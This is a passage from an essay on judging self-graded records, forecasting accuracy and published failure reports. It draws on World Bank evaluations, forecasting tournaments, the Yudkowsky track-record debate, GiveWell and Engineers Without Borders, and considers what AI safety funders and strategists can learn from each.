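When a World Bank project ends, the staff responsible for it write a report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale. The Independent Evaluation Group, which is part of the World Bank Group but separate from the staff who run projects, then reviews the report and gives its own rating. The World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016) reports that the evaluators downgraded 34% of projects in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* reports a gap between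 the two sets of ratings of 18% in 2019 and 15% in 2020, though it may measure the gap differently.

A downgrade can be small. Rana (2019), in *$66m project termed ‘moderately satisfactory’*, describes an education project in Sindh, Pakistan, that staff rated satisfactory and evaluators rated moderately satisfactory, one step lower.

A downgrade also doesn't always mean that staff had hidden a failure. In a random sample of 105 downgrades, the evaluators cited weak or missing evidence in 70%. Many of those projects may have worked, but nobody had collected the data to show it. Evidence is often weak or missing in AI safety grantmaking too. More than a third of the money Sempere reviewed had gone to grants with almost no public trace, and he had to decide how to treat them. The World Bank's evaluators count missing evidence against a project, which gives staff a reason to collect it.

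Checking the ratings also changes how staff give them. Some propose a lower rating than they think a project deserves, to avoid a downgrade. This narrows the gap between their ratings and the reviewers' without making anyone better informed. In a summary of the same evaluation, the Independent Evaluation Group found that staff treated self-evaluation as compliance and were less candid.

The outside check also has limits. The Independent Evaluation Group reviews every completed project (307 in the 2025 fiscal year), but it works from a desk, using the staff's report and an interview with the last team leader, so it may miss anything the staff left out. It also judges each project against the project's own objectives, so a project that aimed only to widen access to a service can earn a good rating without evidence that anyone's life improved, as the group acknowledges in *Results and Performance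 of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024).

The 44-point drop in Kurzweil's success rate and the downgrading of 34% of World Bank projects measure different things, so they can't be averaged into a standard discount for self-grading. It is more useful to compare how the grading was done. World Bank staff rate projects against written objectives and know that someone will check every rating, whereas Kurzweil interpreted his own loosely worded predictions and published the total before anyone checked them. Most self-graded records in AI safety also lack a routine outside check, so their reliability depends heavily on how precisely the claims are worded. Self-grading makes little difference for a benchmark score on a fixed date, but a gap like Kurzweil's is quite possible for a claim that a grantee's work was influential or that hype had faded.

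### How many predictions are enough?

Suppose the grading is perfectly fair, and each prediction answers a yes-or-no question that an uninformed person would get right half the time. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time in the long run has a real advantage, but it takes a long record to show it.

The usual way to plan such a test sets two limits. Someone who is only guessing should look different from a guesser no more than 5% of the time, counting unusually bad results as well as unusually good ones. The test should also detect the 60% forecaster at least 80% of the time. These limits correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of predictions needed is:

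n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The number falls quickly as the forecaster gets better:

| True success rate | Independent predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Choosing between two people is harder because both records are uncertain. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and they answer different questions, a strategist needs about 388 predictions from each to tell who is more accurate.

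Spicer graded 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions, Brooks made 43, and the State of AI Report has 69. Any of these records could reveal a very good forecaster, but none is long enough to reliably identify one who is right 60% of the time. GiveWell's record of 198 settled forecasts and Open Philanthropy's of 743 are longer, but many people contributed to them, so they reveal more about each organization than about any one grantmaker.

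It takes fewer predictions to detect skill when the predictions are long shots. If well-informed people would have got only 10% of a set right and the forecaster got 30%, about 24 predictions would be enough. But this requires knowing the 10% figure, and Kurzweil's graders had no equivalent. Several readers asked what success rate chance would have produced, and nobody could tell them.

If a forecaster gets 7 out of 10 predictions right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. Someone with a true accuracy of 35% would get 7 or more right only about 2.5% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 93% would get 7 or fewer right about as rarely. If a hundred people on a forum each published ten coin flips as forecasts, about 17 of them would get at least 7 right.

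### Predictions that succeed or fail together

All of these calculations assume that each prediction is a separate test, but predictions about AI are rarely independent. Someone who expects fast progress will probably predict high benchmark scores, high revenue and heavy spending on chips. Most of those predictions will come true if progress is fast and fail if it is slow, so the record mostly tests one belief, however many predictions it contains.

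One of Armstrong's readers gave the extreme example of a person who makes a thousand predictions about computer performance, one per minute, so that nearly all of them would be right or wrong together.

There is a simple formula for how much this matters. If the correlation between any two results is ρ, then n predictions carry about as much information about the success rate as this many independent ones:

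effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in a set of predictions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, ten predictions provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, twenty as much as 3.0, and a thousand only as much as 3.3. The 0.3 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but the published records show errors in the same direction within a given year. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in 2025, and her 2026 forecasts have mostly been too low. Seven of the 15 numbers in the first grading of *AI 2027* were about computing power, so their errors may also be correlated.

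A reader can learn more from a short record by looking for predictions that don't all follow from the same belief. Anyone who expected AI to advance quickly in 2025 could have predicted higher revenue. Predicting that revenue would rise while public concern barely changed also required a judgement about how people respond to AI, and that prediction would have been right.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

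Even two hundred independent predictions about next year would give a strategist only limited evidence, because the most important decisions depend on what happens much later.

To find evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, Muehlhauser also commissioned a follow-up study from researchers who had already graded a large collection of old forecasts, but he learned little from that too. Forecasters in the exercises he examined seldom gave probabilities, so he couldn't check their calibration. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard to be accurate.

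The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but it mostly covers shorter periods. Forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project usually looked one to six months ahead. An earlier project asked political experts about events up to 25 years away, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser checked that project's results and found that accuracy declined less over time than he had expected, though people often cite the project for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance after about five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer forecasts. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. So long-range forecasting skill seems to exist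 for some subjects, but a good record in one doesn't guarantee skill in another.

Kurzweil's longer-range predictions were less accurate. The same 1999 book also contains predictions for 2019, and in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), the sequel to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong. Someone who had relied on the ten-year results would have expected too much of the twenty-year predictions.

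Tetlock's questions also differ in kind from a strategist's. He could write them carefully, with a complete set of possible answers and often a record of how common each answer had been. Muehlhauser says most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting questions were imprecise, because the things that mattered most to a grant decision were nearly impossible to state exactly. Many also had no useful record of past outcomes.

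A strategist also needs to know what difference an action would make. In a 2020 application to the Long-Term Future Fund, the economist David Bernard distinguished "state" forecasts, which predict what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, which compare the world in which someone acts with the world in which they don't. Most forecasting research is about state forecasts. The fund gave him up to $55,000 to test how the accuracy of impact forecasts changes over 1 to 20 years, using randomized trials in the social sciences, where researchers can measure an action's effect directly. AI safety has few trials of that kind, and none of a strategy for the whole field.

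### What the tournament found

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute began its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that June, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

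The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy. The most accurate group was not consistently more or less worried about risks up to 2100 than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and those views were near zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so the institute could only test whether accurate forecasters tended to agree with each other about it. The test was also fairly weak, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which would hide any modest relationship.

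The overall scores also conceal a difference on AI. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across all the questions, yet the experts had given much higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
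| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought these outcomes unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts did worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts may simply have expected more from technology in general, which would have made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

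One way to measure how strongly the AI results favour the experts is to divide the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters'. The ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts had the better picture of AI progress. But all four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single test, the overall ratio is only between 2 and 4.

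Even strong evidence about who understands AI progress would leave a large disagreement about risk. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The two groups worked together to find the questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Using short-range forecasts this way is better than using them to calculate an overall accuracy score, because the participants agree in advance on why each answer matters.

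The tournament supports relying on a group for short-range planning. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median was also more accurate than assuming nothing would change, but it was no more accurate than extending the current trend. A strategist planning for next year can use the median and the trend line without deciding which forecaster is best.

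### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Some strategists have to decide how much weight to give one person's views. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, had written that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and many readers who couldn't assess the arguments gave his confidence a lot of weight. Garfinkel argued that they shouldn't defer to him more than to any other intelligent person who had spent a reasonable amount of time thinking about AI risk.

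He based this on six parts of Yudkowsky's record. Three of them, which he considered fairly clear-cut, were forecasts:

| Date | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, causing human extinction by default |
| 2001 | His own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 |
| 2008 | AI would leap ahead suddenly, in a single project, without needing much computing power |

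The other three were more open to dispute. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had serious gaps, and had put too much trust in "coherence arguments", which hold that a sufficiently capable agent must act as if it were maximizing some fixed goal. He also complained that Yudkowsky hadn't acknowledged how mixed his record was. These are criticisms of judgement, and no event can settle them the way the arrival of 2010 settled the nanotechnology forecast.

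One objection was that the oldest claims are weak evidence about Yudkowsky now. He was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, as Garfinkel noted, and he later disowned much of his early writing. He also changed his mind about the dangers of AI soon after the forecast and redirected MIRI's research, which is partly a point in his favour.

Readers also objected that Garfinkel had collected failures without searching similarly for successes. The most important omission was that Yudkowsky had taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously long before most AI researchers did. This is the missing denominator problem again. A well-calibrated person who gives 95% to each of three independent claims has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being wrong about all three. But if those three are the only failures among 60 such claims, the person was wrong 5% of the time, which matches 95% confidence. Yudkowsky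 didn't attach a probability to each claim, and no one has a full list of them, so readers can't tell which case is closer to his.

The 2008 claim comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance more gradually and through many separate contributions. Garfinkel judged that the years since had counted against Yudkowsky, because progress had been fairly continuous and had needed enormous computing power. Yudkowsky had already argued the opposite in 2017, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. He said that events had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate. Each has some evidence for his view, and in a debate that long, the verdict depends largely on which claim is graded. Garfinkel was grading the claims about computing power and sudden jumps, while Yudkowsky was grading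 the claim that a simple, general system could overtake years of accumulated human knowledge.

Richard Ngo agreed that some people gave Yudkowsky too much weight but strongly rejected Garfinkel's method. He argued that anyone who does original work on a new subject will have a mixed record. Many other thinkers, he said, have no comparable failures because they never made large claims, and most of them didn't have the important early ideas. He thought a record should show whether someone has produced insights that others missed. Garfinkel wanted to know whether readers should adopt Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe, and a habit of making overconfident, dramatic predictions matters a great deal to that question.

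I think these positions conflict less than the tone of the argument suggested.

 

Someone's ideas can be well worth reading even if their probabilities are unreliable. A grantmaker might reasonably follow Ngo when choosing which researchers to fund, but should worry about Garfinkel's three forecasts when estimating how likely catastrophe is. However, three related misses are far too few to measure overconfidence.

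A later forecast is easier to grade. By early 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to advance more smoothly, had both estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be the better judge of AI's pace could now put about 67% on Yudkowsky. The result has much less bearing on whether AI will kill everyone, a question on which they disagree far more.

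## Do these practices change decisions, or mainly earn trust?

People who publish their mistakes and forecasts can use them to make better decisions. They may also publish because it makes other people trust them. Each purpose would lead them to publish different things:

| | If the aim is to learn | If the aim is a good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the entries | Recent | Old |
| Importance | Large enough to affect decisions | Minor |
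| State at publication | Often unsolved | Already fixed |
| Coverage | As complete as possible | Whatever the author picks |
| What happens next | Later choices change | Nothing in particular |

The comparison is imperfect, since a careful organization's entries may be old because it fixed the causes long ago. An organization that only wanted to learn could keep its list private, as 80,000 Hours now does, so publishing suggests some interest in what outsiders think. That interest can be honest. The same practice can both change decisions and earn trust. Checks on its chlorine dispensers led GiveWell to end a grant, and publishing the results gave donors a reason to trust it.

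### Ten years of failure reports

The clearest example of the difference between changing decisions and earning trust comes from international development. Engineers Without Borders Canada sends volunteers to work on poverty in Africa. According to its *2017 Failure Report* (2018), a volunteer named Nick Jimenez asked in January 2008 how the organization could claim to value humility when it often boasted and rarely discussed its failures in public. A year later, he and a few colleagues brought 100 copies of a report on their own failures to the annual meeting, which surprised the board and the chief executive. The leaders considered the risk of losing funders and decided to support the idea.

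Reporting its mistakes quickly improved Engineers Without Borders' reputation. GiveWell's 2010 blog post *Engineers Without Borders earns “Notable” distinction* commended the group "without knowing anything else" about its work, though GiveWell had never come across it before. GiveWell liked that the reports described real misjudgements, such as failing to foresee how holidays would delay a project, rather than "quasi-failures" like raising too little money.

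In 2011 Engineers Without Borders launched a website, Admitting Failure, for other aid groups to post their own stories. Ashley Good, who ran it, said in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Thriving on Failure*, "Failure's only bad when it's repeated." *How Engineers Without Borders learned to embrace failure* (Deby, 2011) describes one early example, a system for monitoring water supplies in Malawi that the government couldn't afford to maintain after the funding ended.

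In her foreword to Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2012 Failure Report* (2012), Good wrote that similar failures kept appearing year after year and that, as a learning tool, the report was "most certainly its own failure". The same edition describes another monitoring system in Malawi, this time for sanitation, which local officials couldn't afford the fuel to run. Good thought the reports did attract staff and funders who liked the organization's willingness to take risks.

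Alix Krahn, a student volunteer, explained why in that edition. In December 2010 she met a member of parliament and learned that he already had a relationship with the national office, which hadn't told her chapter. She submitted this to the 2011 report as a failure of communication, but a year later "very little" had changed. She noticed that the people who suffer from a failure are often not the people who can fix its cause, and that hardly anyone followed up after the report came out. She gave the report some credit because Good had responded to her story by suggesting that she talk to the head of advocacy.

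By 2017 most of the stories were about small failures. Five of the eight came from volunteer chapters, including one about a fundraising chess tournament that was meant to draw 400 people but drew 25 and raised $250. Students in Sherbrooke wrote that they had ignored the lessons of an earlier failure report when they organized their annual event, and that they hadn't appointed anyone to run it until several weeks into the term.

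Good claimed in the 2017 edition that the organization had not lost "a single donor or partner" because of the reports. She had an interest in saying so, since by then she had founded Fail Forward, a consultancy that helps other organizations do the same. It is also hard to know whether a report put off someone who never donated. But the claim is plausible, because few donors would leave over something as minor as a chess tournament.

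More serious failures are harder to publish. In Briarpatch's *What do we do when humanitarians are the disaster?*, a former staff member of Engineers Without Borders Canada writes that she reported her supervisor for harassing her in Malawi in 2011, and that the organization had her sign a non-disclosure agreement in 2013. The organization was publishing failure reports throughout this period, and none of the eight stories in the 2017 edition is about such a complaint. In the *Board of Directors Statement of Confidence in EWB’s Culture, Policies and Leadership*, the board rejects "false and damaging narratives" about the organization's past. It names no case, citing privacy, and says an independent audit found the organization's policies well above the standard for the aid sector. Whoever is right, privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are strong reasons to keep such complaints out of a voluntary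 report.

### A critique that moved money

GiveWell has better evidence of learning. Its 2023 red-teaming exercise turned up four mistakes in its research on four top charities and ten areas that needed more work. Staff predicted how much fixing these would change GiveWell's 2024 grants. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, from December 2025, compares that prediction with an estimate of what happened:

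| | Predicted | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made only because of the exercise | $5–40 million | About $37 million |
| Grants avoided because of the exercise | $5–40 million | About $20 million |
| All grants | About $325 million | About $340 million |

The predicted ranges were so wide that they were easy to hit, but the effect was large. About 11% of the money went to grants that GiveWell thinks it wouldn't otherwise have made.

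Most of the change came from comparing several sources for figures on death and disease, which GiveWell had usually taken from a single source. This correction accounts for about $34 million of the added grants and $14 million of the avoided ones. In Chad, for instance, GiveWell found that its usual source greatly underestimated malaria, and it directed more than $29 million to preventing the disease there.

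GiveWell's public mistakes page lists an error about mosquito nets. Correcting it lowered the nets' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25% but changed no grant decisions. A donor reading the page couldn't have known which errors affected where the money went.

GiveWell also rated its progress on each problem from 0 to 10. The four mistakes average 7.5 and the other ten problems average 6.2, with no score above 8. The lowest score, a 4, is for investigating factors that its models may miss. These ratings are subjective, and some of the evidence behind them measures effort, such as the 240 days staff spent at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before. GiveWell thinks this outside contact helped it avoid about $4 million in grants, but that is its own estimate, as are all the others. A changed grant also isn't necessarily a better one. Someone would have to check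 later whether the new money in Chad prevented as many deaths as GiveWell expected.

Even so, the exercise fits the learning column of the first table well. The problems were recent and important, many remain partly unsolved, and GiveWell changed its choices. Its staff could have done all this in private, but publishing it gave readers a list of promised next steps, which the follow-up goes through one by one. They can see, for instance, that GiveWell considered paying for new surveys of vitamin A deficiency but hasn't funded any, because it thinks they cost too much for what they would reveal.

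### Forecasts that don't affect the decision

At Open Philanthropy, the link between recording predictions and making decisions was weaker. Prieto reported in his 2022 slides that not everyone there found it valuable to write predictions about grants, partly because the predictions were disconnected from decisions. Another reason was a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because a question precise enough to score, such as whether a grantee will hire two people, may have little to do with why the grant is worth making.

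Giving the forecasts more influence could make them less reliable. Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people try to score well on it. Grant investigators chose and scored their own questions, so if promotions depended on Brier scores, they could choose easier questions.

Prieto also pointed out that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. Public forecasting sites partly address this by awarding more points for popular questions, and prediction markets do so by attracting more money to some questions than to others. Both methods need many people to forecast the same event, but each of Open Philanthropy's questions had only one forecaster. Prieto wondered whether investigators should spend less time on predictions about single grants and more on broad questions of strategy.

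It is hard to find an AI safety organization that has publicly changed course because of a published review, and even the nearest cases don't clearly show this. 80,000 Hours gave other careers more prominence after discovering that readers thought it cared mostly about AI, but a staff member's informal poll prompted that change, not a published review. The AI Futures Project used its grading of *AI 2027* to calculate new dates for the story, but this changed a forecast rather than a programme of work. Some managers of the Long-Term Future Fund found Sempere's private verdicts useful, but they didn't say which later grants the verdicts affected.

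Funders may have learned a lot from such reviews without announcing it, so I think the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that reviews have no effect. But without public examples, outsiders can't use later decisions to check whether a funder has learned anything.

### Using a good record to win an audience

Evidence that records earn trust is much easier to find. Scott Alexander, who had volunteered on *AI 2027*, opened Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. "He got it all right", Alexander wrote, then added that this wasn't literally true and listed three errors. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, about three years earlier than he had predicted. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't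 happen. Spicer's independent grading found 54% of the predictions fully correct, which supports a more modest version of Alexander's claim.

Most readers couldn't check the model behind *AI 2027*, so the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was a good reason to take it seriously. Alexander also disclosed the earlier forecast's misses and warned that the team didn't expect to be as lucky again. But the 2021 forecast attracted attention because it had turned out well. Someone who wrote an equally detailed forecast that year and got most of it wrong would have been less likely to find an audience for a sequel.

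Alexander presents other credentials in the same way in his introduction. He mentions that one team member ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND, and he describes another member's venture fund as having done a "more practical form" of forecasting by investing early in Anthropic. That investment succeeded, but readers would need to know about the fund's other investments to judge how much skill it took.

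Organizations that explain why they publish their mistakes mostly talk about outsiders. Giving What We Can gives three reasons: to acknowledge how its mistakes affected others, to share information about problems people may have noticed, and to help readers assess whether its corrections are adequate. Alexander says his list is meant to help people judge his credibility. Fail Forward's *Failure Reports A How To Guide* (2016) goes further and recommends failure reports as a starting point for changing an organization. Stated reasons are weak evidence, since people are unlikely to admit to publishing errors for publicity. But the reasons Giving What We Can and Alexander give are about being accountable to readers. They hardly claim that their pages improve decisions, so it would be unfair to fault the pages for not doing so.

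### When is an admission good evidence?

A made-up example shows when a published list of failures works as a costly signal. Suppose a charity would gain $50,000 in donations from people who admire it for publishing its failures. A complete list would lose it $20,000 in other donations if it is careful and $200,000 if it is careless. Only the careful charity would gain money overall by publishing, so donors can reasonably trust a charity that publishes.

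If each charity can choose which failures to include, both can probably find a few harmless ones that cost them only $5,000. Both then publish, and donors can't tell which is which. Old, minor and already fixed entries are therefore weak signals, whatever the author's motives.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news if they know it has information. For example, five charities might have made one, two, three, four and five serious errors respectively last year. Each can prove its own number, and donors know this.

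1. If all five stay silent, donors assume the average, which is three. The charities with one and two errors do better by publishing.
2. The average among the silent ones is now four, so the charity with three errors publishes.
3. That leaves an average of 4.5, so the charity with four errors publishes as well.
4. Donors can now work out that the remaining charity made five.

Even the charity with four errors ends up publishing them voluntarily. In theory, then, a strategist could learn a lot from an AI safety organization's lack of a mistakes page.

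The argument fails when a charity might have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose half of all charities have never counted their errors, and donors can't tell which. Most of the silent charities are then uninformed, with three errors on average. If the informed charities with four and five errors also stay silent, the silent group averages about 3.4. A charity with three errors still gains by publishing, but those with four or five look better if they say nothing.

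Another problem with mistakes pages is that nobody can prove they are complete. A charity that made five errors can publish three, and readers can verify each entry without knowing that any are missing. It therefore matters a lot whether readers know how many entries there should be. If a funder commits in advance to reviewing every grant above a certain size, a missing review is easy to notice.

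### Do donors reward an organization for owning up?

Willems and Faulk, in *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?* (2019), tested how donors respond when a charity reveals its own fraud. They asked American adults to imagine that they had given $100 to a fictional charity called EarthLove the previous year, then asked how much they would give this year. Some participants read only a description of the charity. Others also read about a fraud, either a severe one involving three board members or a milder one involving a single employee. The study also varied what these participants were told about who had revealed the fraud.

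The first two experiments had 298 and 214 participants, and the third repeated both with 2,371. The average gifts were:

| What participants read | Severe fraud, first experiment | Milder fraud, second experiment | Severe fraud, third experiment | Milder fraud, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $94 | $107 | $102 | $102 |
| Fraud, source not mentioned | $58 | $80 | $59 | $74 |
| The charity revealed it | $76 | $100 | $64 | $78 |
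| A newspaper revealed it | $59 | $67 | $55 | $76 |
| Both revealed it | $76 | $55 | $55 | $73 |

In the small experiments, self-disclosure seemed to recover half or more of the lost donations, but the differences weren't statistically significant. In the large one, severe fraud cut the average gift by about $43, and the charity's own disclosure recovered only about $5 of that, which also wasn't significant. Judging from the published spread of answers, the true effect could range from a further loss of about $5 to a recovery of about $15. Ratings of the charity's trustworthiness did differ between the severe-fraud groups, and Willems and Faulk think early disclosure might begin to repair trust even if it doesn't bring donations back immediately.

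These averages also give a rough price for honesty. In the third experiment, a charity that hid a severe fraud successfully would receive about $102 per donor. If a newspaper found out, it would receive $55, and if the charity revealed the fraud itself, $64. Disclosure therefore pays only if the chance of exposure is above about 80%:

(101.50 − 64.21) ÷ (101.50 − 54.82) ≈ 0.80

For the milder fraud the figure is about 91%. Neither figure is precise, because the gap between the charity's disclosure and the newspaper's is uncertain. But the fraud itself caused most of the damage, so a charity that expects to keep a fraud secret has a strong financial reason to do so. Disclosing the fraud anyway would be a costly signal that donors should value, though the participants barely rewarded disclosure.

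The participants were imagining donations to an invented charity, and fraud is much worse than a grant that didn't work. Studies of real charities are more encouraging about openness. Willems and Faulk cite earlier research on tax filings, in which charities that voluntarily disclosed a fraud suffered less financially, though they note that this research assumes donors knew about the disclosures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations, Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds* (2019) describes research on more than 14,000 charity profiles, which linked openness about finances and governance to higher donations. However, charities that choose to be open may also be better run, and publishing accounts is different from admitting a bad decision.

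Neither kind of study tests the choice an AI safety group usually faces, which is whether to tell funders that a research project was a poor bet. Specialist funders might well react better than the participants did, since a grantmaker who expects most projects to fail could treat a frank report as a sign of good judgement. But a group that depends on one or two funders risks more by reporting frankly than a charity with thousands of small donors does.

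### Who bears the cost of candour?

Publishing a failure often embarrasses someone other than the person who decided to publish it. When a funder publishes a verdict on a grant, most of the harm falls on the grantee, so Sempere kept most of his verdicts private.

Within an organization, the burden of admitting mistakes can fall on junior people. The failure reports from Engineers Without Borders usually named their authors, many of whom were students. One apologized for relentless optimism, another for pride and disorganization. Krahn complained that the format made one person responsible for learning from or fixing the problem, even when the cause lay elsewhere in the organization. She thought solving the communication failure in her own story would take several parts of the organization, including the national office's advocacy team.

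Leaders have more power to fix problems and usually more to lose by admitting them. In Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2013 EWB Failure Report* (2013), a contributor who ran a separate non-profit described a school computer lab that cost $50,000 to build and, a year after the project began, was helping nobody. The contributor had not mentioned this at quarterly board meetings or in the annual fundraising email to the donors who had paid for the lab. The story came out only later, too late to help the board and the donors decide what to do about the lab.
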